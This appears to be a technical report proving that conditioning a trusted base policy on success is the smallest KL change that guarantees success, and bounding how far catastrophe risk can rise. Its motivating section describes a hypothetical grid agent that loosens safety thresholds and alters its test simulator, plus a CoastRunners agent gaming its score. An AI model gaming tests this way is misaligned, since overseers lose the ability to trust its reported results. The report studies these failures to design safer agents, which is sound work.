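# The success-conditioned base policy as the smallest KL change that guarantees success

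## The question and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that sets how likely an agent is to take each available action in each situation. Many proposals for making agents safe start from a base policy, which is a policy the designers already trust, such as the habits of a competent person or the output of a pretrained language model. Suppose the base policy achieves some goal only some of the time, and the designers want a policy that always achieves it but otherwise changes as little as possible. If they measure change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the policy they want is the base policy conditioned on success. This means the agent behaves as the base policy does in its successful runs.

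### Why ask for a small change

Designers have reason to want a small change because they cannot write down everything that matters to them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. To keep passing the tests, it alters the simulator. The agent now scores well on both measures but has made a catastrophic blackout much more likely. Its designers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

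Marklund and colleagues support the point with a lower bound on how much information a safe objective must contain. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs in reserve. The agent needs a reserve because most outcomes on any list will turn out to be unattainable. For the grid agent, they suggest that picking out a single outcome takes terabytes, and that the agent needs perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which isn't true of human preferences. A second version assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes and not at all between them. The bound is therefore better evidence that lists of prohibitions leave out harmful outcomes than for any particular number of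 bits.

Milder cases have already occurred. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a system that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners and maximised its score by circling endlessly to hit a single boost, without finishing the race. Carey divides what a designer wants into an explicit reward, which the agent receives, and an implicit reward, which is never written down. The designer can leave a requirement out of the explicit reward as long as the demonstrations respect it. In Carey's formal version, the implicit reward must average at least some figure −k over the demonstrations, so demonstrators may sometimes do harm if the harm is small on average.

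A base policy can carry requirements that its designers never stated. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by Jessica Taylor, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. An AI system with the goal of lowering cancer rates could do so by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. That action would have a very low weight even if no one had prohibited it, because people who set out to treat cancer hardly ever do it. Trust in the base policy can also be narrow. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) require only that the trusted policy avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.

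### Trajectories and the success event

A trajectory is one complete run of the agent: every action it took and everything the environment did in response. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, writes it as an alternating sequence of states and actions that stops at a terminal state. Write π0(a | s) for the probability that the base policy takes action a in state s. The probability of a trajectory is then a product with two kinds of factor, the policy's and the environment's:

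P0(trajectory) = Pr(s1) × π0(a1 | s1) × Pr(s2 | s1, a1) × π0(a2 | s2) × …

P0 is the distribution over trajectories under the base policy. Language models are the simplest case. Given some text, a base language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that multiplying these probabilities gives a distribution over whole texts. If the three tokens of an answer have successive probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model produces that answer with probability 0.01. In Russo's terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The environment's factors all equal 1 because it only appends the token.

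The success event, S, is the set of trajectories that count as success. Any test that gives a yes or a no can decide membership, such as whether the final answer is correct or whether another model approves. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses a separate safety classifier to accept or reject a language model's responses. The base success rate, q = P0(S), is the probability that the base policy succeeds, and everything that follows requires it to be above zero. A catastrophe event, C, is a set of trajectories to be avoided, with base catastrophe rate c = P0(C). The designers may be unable to say what belongs to C. C can also overlap with S, as it does for the grid agent, whose tampering the test counts as success.

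In an invented example with specific values for these quantities, an assistant has a task, and its plans under the base policy fall into five kinds.

| Kind of plan | Base probability | Success? | Catastrophe? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Careful success | 0.015 | yes | no |
| Hurried success | 0.00495 | yes | no |
| Success by catastrophic means | 0.00005 | yes | yes |
| Harmless failure | 0.97995 | no | no |
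| Catastrophic failure | 0.00005 | no | yes |

In 100,000 runs, the assistant succeeds about 2,000 times, so q = 0.02. About 10 runs are catastrophic, so c = 0.0001, and half of those pass the success test. The designers can estimate q by running the assistant and counting successes. They may have no way to tell which runs are catastrophic, in which case they can't distinguish the five catastrophic successes from the others.

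Conditional probability is the probability of an event within a restricted set of cases. For any event A, P0(A | S) = P0(A and S) / P0(S). For example, 0.015/0.02, or three quarters, of the assistant's successful runs are careful. Applying the same division to every trajectory gives the success-conditioned distribution, P0(· | S). In this distribution, failures have probability zero and each success has 1/q times its former probability, where 1/q is 50 for the assistant. An event's multiplier is the ratio of its new probability to its base probability. Careful success goes from 0.015 to 0.75, so its multiplier is 50.

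The success target, p, is the probability of success that designers require. A target of p = 1 is a guarantee, and a target below 1 is what the optimisation literature calls a chance constraint. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) states goals in this form, with a minimum probability for each desirable event and a maximum for each undesirable one. Designers who could describe the catastrophe would do well to cap its probability directly, but the problem is harder when they cannot describe it.

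### KL divergence

For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every outcome x. It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the multiplier. It equals zero when the two distributions are the same and is positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give an answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

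Suppose that a new policy changes only how often the assistant succeeds, and leaves the proportions within the successes and within the failures alone. Then success and failure are the only two outcomes that matter, and the sum has two terms:

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With q = 0.02 and a target of p = 0.5, this is 0.5 ln 25 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.98), which comes to 1.61 − 0.34 = 1.27 nats. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same formula to AI systems that recommend one of two options, to find the least divergence needed to bring a system to the point of reversing its preference. A system that favours one option 98% of the time needs 1.27 nats to reach an even split, by the same calculation as the assistant's. Raising the assistant's target to p = 0.9 increases the minimum divergence to 3.20 nats. At p = 1 the second term vanishes, leaving log(1/q), which here is ln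 50, or 3.91 nats (5.64 bits).

Cohen and colleagues interpret such divergences as expected evidence. Suppose an observer sees the agent's actions but doesn't know which of two policies produced them. If the new policy did, the divergence is the amount of evidence for it that the observer can expect to gain. (Their definition uses whichever environment responses make this evidence strongest.) An assistant that follows the success-conditioned distribution produces each of its runs 50 times as often as the base policy would, so a single run favours the new policy by odds of 50 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 50 gives the 3.91 nats.

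The order of the two distributions matters. Raising the base policy's chance of success to one half takes a divergence D(P‖P0) of 1.27 nats, but with the arguments swapped the divergence is only 0.60. For a policy that never fails, the swapped divergence is infinite, because the base policy sometimes fails and the new policy gives those runs zero probability. D(P‖P0) stays finite when the new policy drops things the base policy does, but it is infinite if the new policy does anything to which the base policy gives zero probability. D(P‖P0) is therefore the right order for an agent that has to stop failing without inventing strange behaviour.

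### Divergence as a cost

A goal such as "succeed with probability p" is bounded, meaning that once a policy meets it, there is nothing more to achieve. Usually many policies meet the goal, so choosing among them requires a further criterion. Dima and colleagues treat this freedom as an opportunity to make the agent safer. One criterion they propose is KL divergence from a default policy, which the agent might have learned by watching people do similar tasks.

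Engineers would more often minimise energy, time or money. These are sensible things to save, but an agent that minimises one of them over all successful plans will look for an extreme plan, and nothing ensures that this plan is safe. Suppose the assistant's quickest way to succeed is by catastrophic means. If it must succeed in the least time, it will use those means on every run, which raises their probability from 0.00005 under the base policy to 1, a multiplier of 20,000. The resulting policy's divergence from the base policy is ln 20,000, or 9.90 nats, which is two and a half times that of the success-conditioned policy.

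KL divergence does not measure harm. A policy that always chose the careful plan would be better than the success-conditioned one by any ordinary standard, but its divergence from the base policy is larger, at ln(1/0.015), or 4.20 nats. For a given policy, the divergence depends only on how common its choices were under the base policy. Among the base policy's successes, careful plans outnumber catastrophic ones by 300 to 1. Conditioning on success keeps that ratio, so any safety the method has comes from the base policy.

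Other measures of distance do this less well. The obvious alternative is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Lee and colleagues note that conditioning on acceptance moves a distribution by a total variation distance of one minus the acceptance rate, which is 0.98 for the assistant. A policy that keeps careful and hurried success at their base probabilities, but moves all the probability of failure onto success by catastrophic means, is also 0.98 from the base policy. It too always succeeds, but it ends in catastrophe 98% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 9.69 nats, compared with 3.91 nats for the conditioned policy. Cohen and colleagues prove a related result about agents that maximise reward within a limit on total variation: the only actions that become more likely are the reward-maximising ones, even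 when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. They also warn that a policy can be close to a learned imitation of trusted people without being close to the people themselves.

Dima and colleagues advise against having the agent choose by minimising any one of their safety criteria alone, including KL divergence, because unintended effects of optimisation were the original problem. They would combine several criteria and keep some randomness in the choice. Their worry is reasonable, but it seems weaker for divergence than for time or energy, because the base policy itself has the lowest possible divergence, and any pressure towards an extreme has to come from the success target. The worry still applies because certain success is an extreme target, and when the base policy rarely succeeds, requiring certainty takes the agent far from what anyone has observed.

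Marklund and colleagues list staying near a base policy among the ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but add that such constraints limit the value an AI system can produce. If the base policy succeeds once in a million runs, guaranteeing success requires a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats from it. The agent's behaviour then consists entirely of successes that were previously too rare for anyone to have examined.

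### Choosing whole trajectories

The first results assume that the agent can choose any distribution over whole trajectories. This is accurate for a language model writing a text, because the model's own choices determine everything in the run. It is less accurate when the environment is random, because the base policy's successful runs then depend partly on its actions and partly on what Russo calls "lucky draws" from the environment, and an agent can copy only the actions. Russo therefore defines the success-conditioned policy, π+, one step at a time: in each state, it takes each action as often as the base policy takes it in that state on runs that end in success. Following π+ reproduces P0(· | S) exactly when the environment is deterministic, but the two can differ when it is random, and π+ may then still fail. The report gives the proof and the bound on catastrophe for the simpler setting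 first, then covers random environments.

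## Why conditioning on success is the smallest change

Let P be any distribution over trajectories under which success is certain, so that P(S) = 1. Its divergence from the base distribution splits into two parts:

D(P‖P0) = D(P‖P0(· | S)) + log(1/q).

If a distribution P always succeeds, its KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/q) plus its KL divergence from the success-conditioned policy, where q is the base policy's probability of success. The first term is the same for every such P. The second is zero when P is the success-conditioned policy and positive otherwise. Among distributions that guarantee success, the success-conditioned policy alone therefore has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy.

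### The proof

Because P never fails, every trajectory x that it can produce belongs to S. For such a trajectory, the definition of conditional probability gives

P0(x) = q × P0(x | S).

Dividing P(x) by each side and taking logarithms gives

log( P(x) / P0(x) ) = log( P(x) / P0(x | S) ) + log(1/q).

Averaging both sides over the trajectories that P produces gives the identity above. The left side becomes D(P‖P0). On the right, the logarithm of P(x)/P0(x | S) becomes D(P‖P0(· | S)), and log(1/q) is unchanged because it doesn't depend on x.

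The proof also uses the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Let t = P0(x | S)/P(x), and average both sides over trajectories x drawn from P. The left side becomes −D(P‖P0(· | S)). The right side is at most zero, because the probabilities that P0(· | S) assigns to the trajectories P can produce add up to at most 1. So the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if t = 1 for every trajectory that P can produce, and then the two distributions are identical.

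*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves the same result in Lemma 5.1, stated in terms of rejection sampling (drawing outputs from a model and keeping only the ones that succeed). The paper uses the lemma to help explain why language models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training.

If q = 0, all the policies that succeed have infinite divergence from the base policy, so minimising divergence doesn't help designers choose between them.

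Conditioning the assistant's base policy on success gives careful success a probability of 0.75, hurried success 0.2475 and success by catastrophic means 0.0025. This conditioned policy has a KL divergence of 3.91 nats from the base policy. By the identity, any other policy that always succeeds has a divergence from the base policy of 3.91 nats plus its divergence from the conditioned policy.

| Policy that always succeeds | Divergence from the conditioned policy (nats) | Divergence from the base policy (nats) |
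|---|---:|---:|
| Success-conditioned | 0 | 3.912 |
| Conditioned, but without catastrophic means | 0.003 | 3.915 |
| Half careful, half hurried | 0.149 | 4.061 |
| Always careful | 0.288 | 4.200 |
| Always hurried | 1.396 | 5.308 |
| Always by catastrophic means | 5.991 | 9.903 |

Removing the catastrophic successes adds only 0.003 nats to the KL divergence. Designers who could recognise them would gladly accept that increase, but the success test doesn't distinguish them from other successes. The theorem identifies the smallest change that guarantees success, which is the only stated requirement here.

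The same identity is useful when P is a target that a model should match. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) applies it to tokenization. A model's tokenizer always splits a given text into tokens in one way, but the model also gives some probability to other token sequences that spell the same text. If the true distribution contains only the tokenizer's sequences, then conditioning the model on producing them brings it closer to the truth by exactly log(1/Z), where Z is the probability the model already gave them. The gain depends only on Z, however good or bad the model was otherwise. For the assistant, every policy that always succeeds is exactly 3.91 nats closer to the conditioned policy than to the base policy, measured by the divergence of that policy from each.

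*Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) considers a model that usually behaves well but produces a few outputs its developers want to remove. It defines the minimal update as the closest distribution, by KL divergence, that avoids the unwanted outputs, and shows that this is the original model conditioned on avoiding them. Success here means avoiding unwanted outputs, so q is close to 1. If 1% of outputs are unwanted, removing them requires a KL change of ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Removing the assistant's failures requires a far larger change because they make up 98% of its runs.

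### The cost as bits of selection

Guaranteeing success requires at least log2(1/q) bits of selection, measured as KL divergence from the base policy, where q is the base policy's success rate. Each time q halves, the minimum rises by one bit. A test that half of the base policy's runs pass requires one bit, and a test that one run in 1,024 passes requires ten. The assistant's success test requires 5.64 bits.

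Selection adds up over several tests. Suppose that designers first require the assistant to succeed and then also require it to be careful. Three quarters of its successful runs are careful, so the further requirement takes log2(1/0.75), or 0.42 bits, for a total of 6.06. Imposing the two requirements in the other order gives the same policy and the same total, although each test's share differs. (Careful plans always succeed, so requiring care first would take all 6.06 bits and leave nothing for success to add.)

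The number of bits depends on q, which reflects how often the base policy does something, not how well it could do it. A task that takes many bits is therefore not necessarily difficult. For example, a language model might hardly ever reply in Latin when nobody asks it to, but reply in good Latin whenever somebody does. Without the request, a Latin reply takes many bits. Changing the prompt changes the base distribution, and may greatly reduce the number of bits without any training.

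### Targets below certainty

Sometimes designers need success only with probability p, where p is between q and 1. Failures then remain possible, so the calculation has to cover them too. A successful trajectory has probability p × P(x | S) under the new distribution and q × P0(x | S) under the base distribution. A failed one has (1 − p) × P(x | not S) and (1 − q) × P0(x | not S). Taking the logarithm of each ratio and averaging under P gives

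D(P‖P0) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))
 + p D(P(· | S)‖P0(· | S)) + (1 − p) D(P(· | not S)‖P0(· | not S)).

The top line depends only on p and q. The bottom line measures how much P has changed the proportions among successes and among failures. It is zero when P leaves both sets of proportions alone, and positive otherwise. The unique minimiser is therefore the mixture

p × P0(· | S) + (1 − p) × P0(· | not S),

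and its cost is the top line. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, give this proof for language models, with a target that the policy must hit exactly. The mixture is also the answer when success must have probability *at least* p. The derivative of the cost with respect to p is log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)), which is positive whenever p exceeds q, so exceeding the target only adds to the cost.

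| Kind of plan | Base policy | Target of 0.9 | Target of 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful success | 0.015 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Hurried success | 0.00495 | 0.22275 | 0.2475 |
| Success by catastrophic means | 0.00005 | 0.00225 | 0.0025 |
| Harmless failure | 0.97995 | 0.099995 | 0 |
| Catastrophic failure | 0.00005 | 0.000005 | 0 |
| Cost in nats | 0 | 3.20 | 3.91 |

With a target success rate of 0.9, every success becomes 45 times as likely and every failure about a tenth as likely. Since these are the only two multipliers, the mixture is also an exponential tilt of the base distribution, with a reward for success and none for failure.

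The minimum KL divergence rises fastest over the last few percentage points of reliability. Raising the assistant's success rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 nats, whereas raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.09. The derivative grows without limit as the success rate p approaches 1, but slowly enough that the divergence remains finite, reaching log(1/q) at p = 1.

A policy can meet the success target and still diverge from the base policy more than necessary. Wang and colleagues show that the excess equals the policy's divergence from the mixture. For a language model, this is the sum, over each token in the texts the policy writes, of the divergence between the policy's next-token distribution and the mixture's. They apply this result to self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that is given extra information, such as a worked solution. The copy may favour one line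 of reasoning or one format when many others would succeed just as often. Learning that preference adds divergence that the success target does not require.

When targets are below 1, meeting a second target can undo the first, which does not happen with guarantees. Suppose that the assistant already meets its success target of 0.9, and its designers then require that at most 1% of runs be hurried successes. The smallest further change that meets this limit cuts hurried successes from 22% to 1% of runs and scales up everything else in proportion, including failures. The failure rate rises from 10% to 12.7%, so the assistant misses its original target.

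*Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, a study of belief revision, finds a similar recency bias in decision makers who follow a class of rules that includes KL minimisation, and suggests that repeated learning may reduce it. Repeating the updates also helps the assistant. In *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, Csiszar (1975) proves that, when the number of outcomes is finite, cycling through linear constraints of this kind converges to the closest distribution that meets them all. For the assistant, that distribution keeps failures at 10% and hurried successes at 1%, makes 88.7% of runs careful successes, and raises catastrophic successes to 0.3%. Guarantees don't need this cycling, because once a policy has zero probability of failing one test, conditioning on another cannot bring those failures back.

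### Other measures of change

If the requirement concerns only success, the smallest change hardly depends on the choice of KL divergence. This is because merging outcomes cannot increase a divergence, a property called data processing. An observer who learns only whether a run succeeded cannot tell two policies apart any better than one who sees the whole run.

Suppose we merge all successful trajectories into one outcome and all failures into another. The base policy then gives these outcomes probabilities q and 1 − q, and every policy that meets the target exactly gives them p and 1 − p. The divergence between these two pairs is a lower bound on the divergence of every such policy from the base policy. The mixture attains this bound because it multiplies the base probabilities of all successes by one factor and those of all failures by another, so merging loses no information that distinguishes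 it from the base policy. The mixture is therefore a minimiser of any divergence that obeys the data processing inequality, and at p = 1 it is the success-conditioned distribution.

One such measure is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (P(x) − P0(x))²/P0(x) over all trajectories. Its minimum is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), which is 1/q − 1 when success is guaranteed (p = 1). The divergence is 49 for the assistant's conditioned policy and 65.7 for always choosing the careful plan.

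Rényi divergences are a whole family of measures, with an order α that sets how much weight goes to the outcomes whose probabilities have risen most:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × log Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1 − α).

As *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) explains, the Rényi divergence D_α tends to the KL divergence as α tends to 1. For the success-conditioned distribution, P(x) is P0(x)/q on every success, so the sum in the definition of D_α is q^(−α) × q, and D_α equals log(1/q) at every order. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) shows that, in general, the divergence never falls as the order rises, and that it is constant exactly when the ratio of the two probabilities is constant wherever P is positive. The ratio is not constant for an assistant that splits its runs evenly between careful and hurried success, so its divergence rises from 4.06 nats at order 1 to 4.21 at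 order 2 and 4.62 in the limit of infinite order.

At infinite order, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest multiplier, so conditioning on success also keeps that multiplier as small as possible. We can also see this directly, because the base probabilities of the successful trajectories add up to q, and guaranteeing success requires their new probabilities to add up to 1. At least one of them must therefore grow by a factor of 1/q or more, and conditioning multiplies each of them by exactly 1/q.

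Data processing doesn't guarantee a unique minimiser. Total variation distance obeys it, so conditioning on success minimises total variation too, at 1 − q. But any policy that always succeeds and makes no successful trajectory less likely than before has the same total variation. This includes the assistant that moves all the probability of failure onto catastrophic means, which is why total variation didn't distinguish it from the conditioned policy. KL divergence and chi-squared divergence are both higher for that assistant, because they increase whenever the probabilities of successful trajectories are multiplied by different factors.

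The direction of the KL divergence matters more. The swapped divergence, D(P0‖P), is infinite for any P that never fails. With a target below 1 it is finite, and *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it much as before:

D(P0‖P) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))
 + q D(P0(· | S)‖P(· | S)) + (1 − q) D(P0(· | not S)‖P(· | not S)).

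The within-success and within-failure terms again vanish when P keeps the base policy's proportions, so the same mixture minimises the divergence, as Wang and colleagues also prove. But the minimum divergence now grows without limit as the target approaches 1. For the assistant, it is 2.16 nats at a target of 0.9, 4.42 at 0.99 and 6.67 at 0.999.

In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues build training labels from an "oracle", meant to be the closest distribution to the original model that is always correct. Their appendix defines the oracle as the q that minimises D(π0‖q), where π0 is the original model. Taken literally, that definition fails whenever the original model gives any probability to a wrong label, because D(π0‖q) is then infinite for every candidate. Minimising D(q‖π0) instead, as in their Lemma 5.1, gives the conditioned distribution. So does minimising D(π0‖q) with a target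 success rate below 1 and then letting the target rise to 1. The definition needs correcting, but they clearly intended the conditioned distribution.

### Where the theorem comes from

The result is much older than its use in machine learning. Solomon Kullback, one of the two statisticians the divergence is named after, studied how to find the distribution closest to a given one among those that satisfy some constraint. Csiszar states the central theorem of this work, the minimum discrimination information theorem, in a general form. An allowed distribution has the smallest divergence if the logarithm of its multiplier, averaged over outcomes, is the same under every allowed distribution. Conditioning on success meets this condition because its multiplier is 1/q on every success, and the allowed distributions produce only successes.

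Csiszar's contribution was to treat the problem as geometry. He called the allowed distribution closest to the base policy the I-projection, by analogy with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. KL divergence plays the role of squared distance, and the identity at the start of this section corresponds to Pythagoras' theorem, with the conditioned distribution at the right angle. The analogy also covers more complicated requirements, such as capping the probabilities of some known harms as well as demanding success. The set of allowed distributions is then still convex, meaning that any average of two allowed distributions is also allowed. If the I-projection exists, convexity makes it unique. Any other allowed distribution diverges from the base policy by more, and the excess is at least its divergence from the I-projection. Csiszar proves that the I-projection exists if the set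 is also closed and contains at least one distribution with finite divergence from the base policy.

Philosophers came to the theorem by asking how people should update their beliefs. On the standard Bayesian view, a person who learns that a proposition E is true should replace each probability P(A) with P(A | E). P. M. Williams argued in 1980 that this rule is a special case of a principle of minimum information, which is to adopt the beliefs that fit the evidence and have the least KL divergence from the old ones. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, remarks that Williams's derivation is underappreciated.

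The mixture for targets below 1 is a case of Jeffrey's rule. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey studied how to update on observations that are too unclear to make anything certain, such as a glimpse by candlelight. The observer then has new probabilities for a few exclusive possibilities and must work out the probabilities of everything else. Jeffrey's rule keeps the old conditional probabilities within each possibility and changes only the weights of the possibilities. When the possibilities are success and failure, with new probabilities p and 1 − p, the result is the mixture.

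Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, explain that the rule assumes the evidence leaves the conditional probabilities within each possibility unchanged. In their example of three yes-or-no outcomes whose order carries no information, someone revising their beliefs needs new probabilities only for the total number of yeses, and the rule supplies the rest. A person revising beliefs has to judge whether the assumption holds in each case, but a designer choosing a policy does not, because keeping these conditional probabilities fixed minimises the change.

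Supporters of minimum information have also tried to derive it from more basic principles. Caticha assumes that beliefs should change only as much as new information requires, and that information about one of two independent systems should not affect beliefs about the other. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* derives KL minimisation from an axiom of conservatism and three others. Caticha reports that an influential earlier set of axioms, by Shore and Johnson, drew criticism and replies to it. A designer who wants only a success guarantee doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because many measures of change lead to the same policy. The independence principle also applies to policies. If two of an agent's tasks are independent under the base policy, conditioning on success at one does not change its behaviour on the other.

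Requirements of other kinds can give stranger results. Van Fraassen had defended minimising KL divergence, partly because it agrees with both Bayesian conditioning and Jeffrey's rule, but *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981) describes a case that troubled him. Private Judy Benjamin is lost on a military exercise. She thinks she is equally likely to be in Blue or Red territory and, if in Red, equally likely to be in the headquarters area or the second company's area. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in the Red headquarters area is 3/4. This seems to give her no information about which territory she is in. Yet minimising KL divergence raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53, and that probability approaches 2/3 as the reported figure approaches 1.

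Williams replied that the limit is correct. If the headquarters area is the only part of Red territory where Benjamin could be, she has ruled out the second company's area, and ordinary conditioning on that fact gives Blue territory a probability of 2/3. Van Fraassen accepted that this might begin to justify the intermediate cases, if someone could show why the answer should vary continuously. The reply is a good defense of the limit, but it doesn't settle what Benjamin should believe when the reported probability is 3/4.

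Changing the proportions within Red territory adds to the divergence in proportion to the probability Benjamin assigns to being there, so shifting some probability to Blue territory reduces the total divergence. The same effect occurs with policies. Suppose an agent attempts half of the tasks it receives and succeeds at half of those, and its designers require it to succeed at three quarters of the tasks it attempts. By the same arithmetic, the policy with the least divergence attempts only about 47% of tasks. Designers who don't want the agent to avoid work should set the target for success over all its runs, which is how p is defined here, and count unattempted tasks as failures.

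## How far the probability of catastrophe can rise

Conditioning on success makes every successful trajectory 1/q times as likely, including any that are catastrophic. Under the success-conditioned policy, the probability of catastrophe is

P0(C | S) = P0(C and S)/q ≤ c/q.

The inequality holds because the catastrophes that pass the success test are a subset of all catastrophes, so their combined base probability is at most c. Designers can use the bound without knowing what belongs to C, as long as they know the base success rate and an upper limit on the base catastrophe rate, although that limit can be hard to establish. Jessica Taylor proved a bound of the same form for quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction of base-policy actions, ranked by expected utility. The bound assumes that the agent can choose its whole trajectory, and it can fail when the environment is random.

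For the assistant, with q = 0.02 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 0.005. The actual probability is 0.0025, because half of the base policy's catastrophes fail the success test and conditioning removes them.

The conditioned policy causes one catastrophe in 400 runs, compared with one in 10,000 under the base policy. But it also succeeds in every run, while the base policy succeeds only once in 50. The base policy therefore causes one catastrophe for every 200 successes, and the conditioned policy causes one for every 400. In general, the base policy causes c/q catastrophes per success on average, and conditioning never increases that ratio.

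### When conditioning raises the risk

Dividing P0(C | S) by c gives the exact multiplier for catastrophe. By Bayes' rule,

P0(C | S)/c = P0(S | C)/q.

Conditioning on success raises the risk of catastrophe if catastrophic runs succeed more often than runs in general, and lowers it if they succeed less often. The assistant's catastrophic runs succeed half the time and its runs in general succeed 2% of the time, so conditioning multiplies the risk by 25. If only one catastrophic run in 100 succeeded, conditioning would halve the risk, from 0.0001 to 0.00005.

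Conditioning on success tends to make accidents rarer. For example, it removes most runs in which an assistant accidentally deletes the files it is working on, because those runs usually fail. Harmful shortcuts become more common because they help the agent pass the test, as when the grid agent loosened its safety thresholds. The multiplier reaches 1/q when every catastrophe counts as a success. Designers who can't describe the catastrophe don't know how often it would pass the test, so they have to plan for a multiplier of 1/q.

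### Costs and lower targets

The same bound applies to harms of varying severity. Let k(x) ≥ 0 be the harm done by trajectory x. The average harm under the conditioned policy is the sum of P0(x) k(x)/q over successful trajectories. Including the failed trajectories would add only nonnegative terms to this sum, so the average harm is at most 1/q times the average under the base policy.

This argument fails if benefits count as negative costs. Suppose the base policy succeeds in 2% of runs, and half of those successes each do 100 units of harm. Another 1% of all runs are failures that each do 100 units of good, and all other runs have zero cost. The average cost under the base policy is zero, but conditioning on success raises it to 50. To use the bound, designers should measure harm on its own, without subtracting unrelated benefits.

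If the success target p is below 1, the policy with the least KL divergence is the mixture of successes and failures described earlier. Its multiplier for catastrophe is

(p/q) × P0(S | C) + ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) × P0(not S | C).

This is a weighted average of the multipliers for successes and failures. The multiplier for successes, p/q, is the larger of the two, so the average is at most p/q. With a target of 0.9, the bound on the assistant's risk of catastrophe falls from 0.005 to 0.0045, and the actual risk falls from 0.0025 to 0.00226. Accepting a 10% failure rate therefore reduces the risk by only about 10%.

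### How rare the catastrophe has to be

The bound is useful only if catastrophe is much rarer than success under the base policy. With the same base catastrophe rate, the bound would be 10% if the assistant succeeded once in 1,000 runs and 100% if it succeeded once in 10,000. Whenever the success probability q is at or below the catastrophe probability c, the bound gives no information, because every success could be catastrophic.

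Each bit of selection doubles the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. If the base policy causes a catastrophe in one of every 10,000 runs, the bound reaches 1 after about 13.3 bits of selection.

If the assistant's designers want the bound to be one in a million, the base catastrophe rate must be at most two in 100 million. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) certifies a base policy from its record, using the standard result that after N runs without a violation, the violation rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. By this result, 95% confidence in a rate of two in 100 million takes about 150 million runs without a catastrophe, and someone has to be able to recognise a catastrophe if one occurs.

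### No guaranteed success has a better worst case

A multiplier of 50 is large, but as shown earlier, no policy that always succeeds has a smaller worst-case multiplier, because the probability of success must rise from 0.02 to 1.

The conditioned policy is the only one that achieves this minimum. Suppose that P always succeeds and that none of its multipliers exceeds 1/q. For every successful trajectory x,

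P(x) ≤ P0(x)/q = P0(x | S).

P(x) and P0(x | S) each sum to 1 over all successful trajectories. If P(x) were smaller than P0(x | S) for one trajectory, it would have to be larger for another, which the inequality rules out, so the two distributions are the same. Checking single trajectories is enough because, as *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* proves, the largest multiplier of any event equals the largest multiplier of any trajectory when the trajectories are countable.

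A similar argument covers designers who know how rare the catastrophe is but not what it consists of. Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks which trajectories are catastrophic, subject to a total base probability of c, where c is below q. Against the conditioned policy, the adversary can make catastrophe no more likely than c/q. Against any other policy that always succeeds, the adversary can rank the successful trajectories by multiplier and pick from the top. The average multiplier over all successes, weighted by base probability, is 1/q. The top-ranked ones have a higher average, so catastrophe becomes more likely than c/q. (This assumes that trajectories are fine-grained enough for the adversary to pick a set with base probability c.)

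The table compares the risk in the running example with this worst case, for a catastrophe with a base rate of 0.0001.

| Policy that always succeeds | Largest multiplier | Risk in the example | Worst-case risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success-conditioned | 50 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Conditioned, but without catastrophic means | 50.1 | 0% | 0.50% |
| Always careful | 66.7 | 0% | 0.67% |
| Half careful, half hurried | 101 | 0% | 1.01% |
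| Always hurried | 202 | 0% | 2.02% |
| Always by catastrophic means | 20,000 | 100% | 100% |

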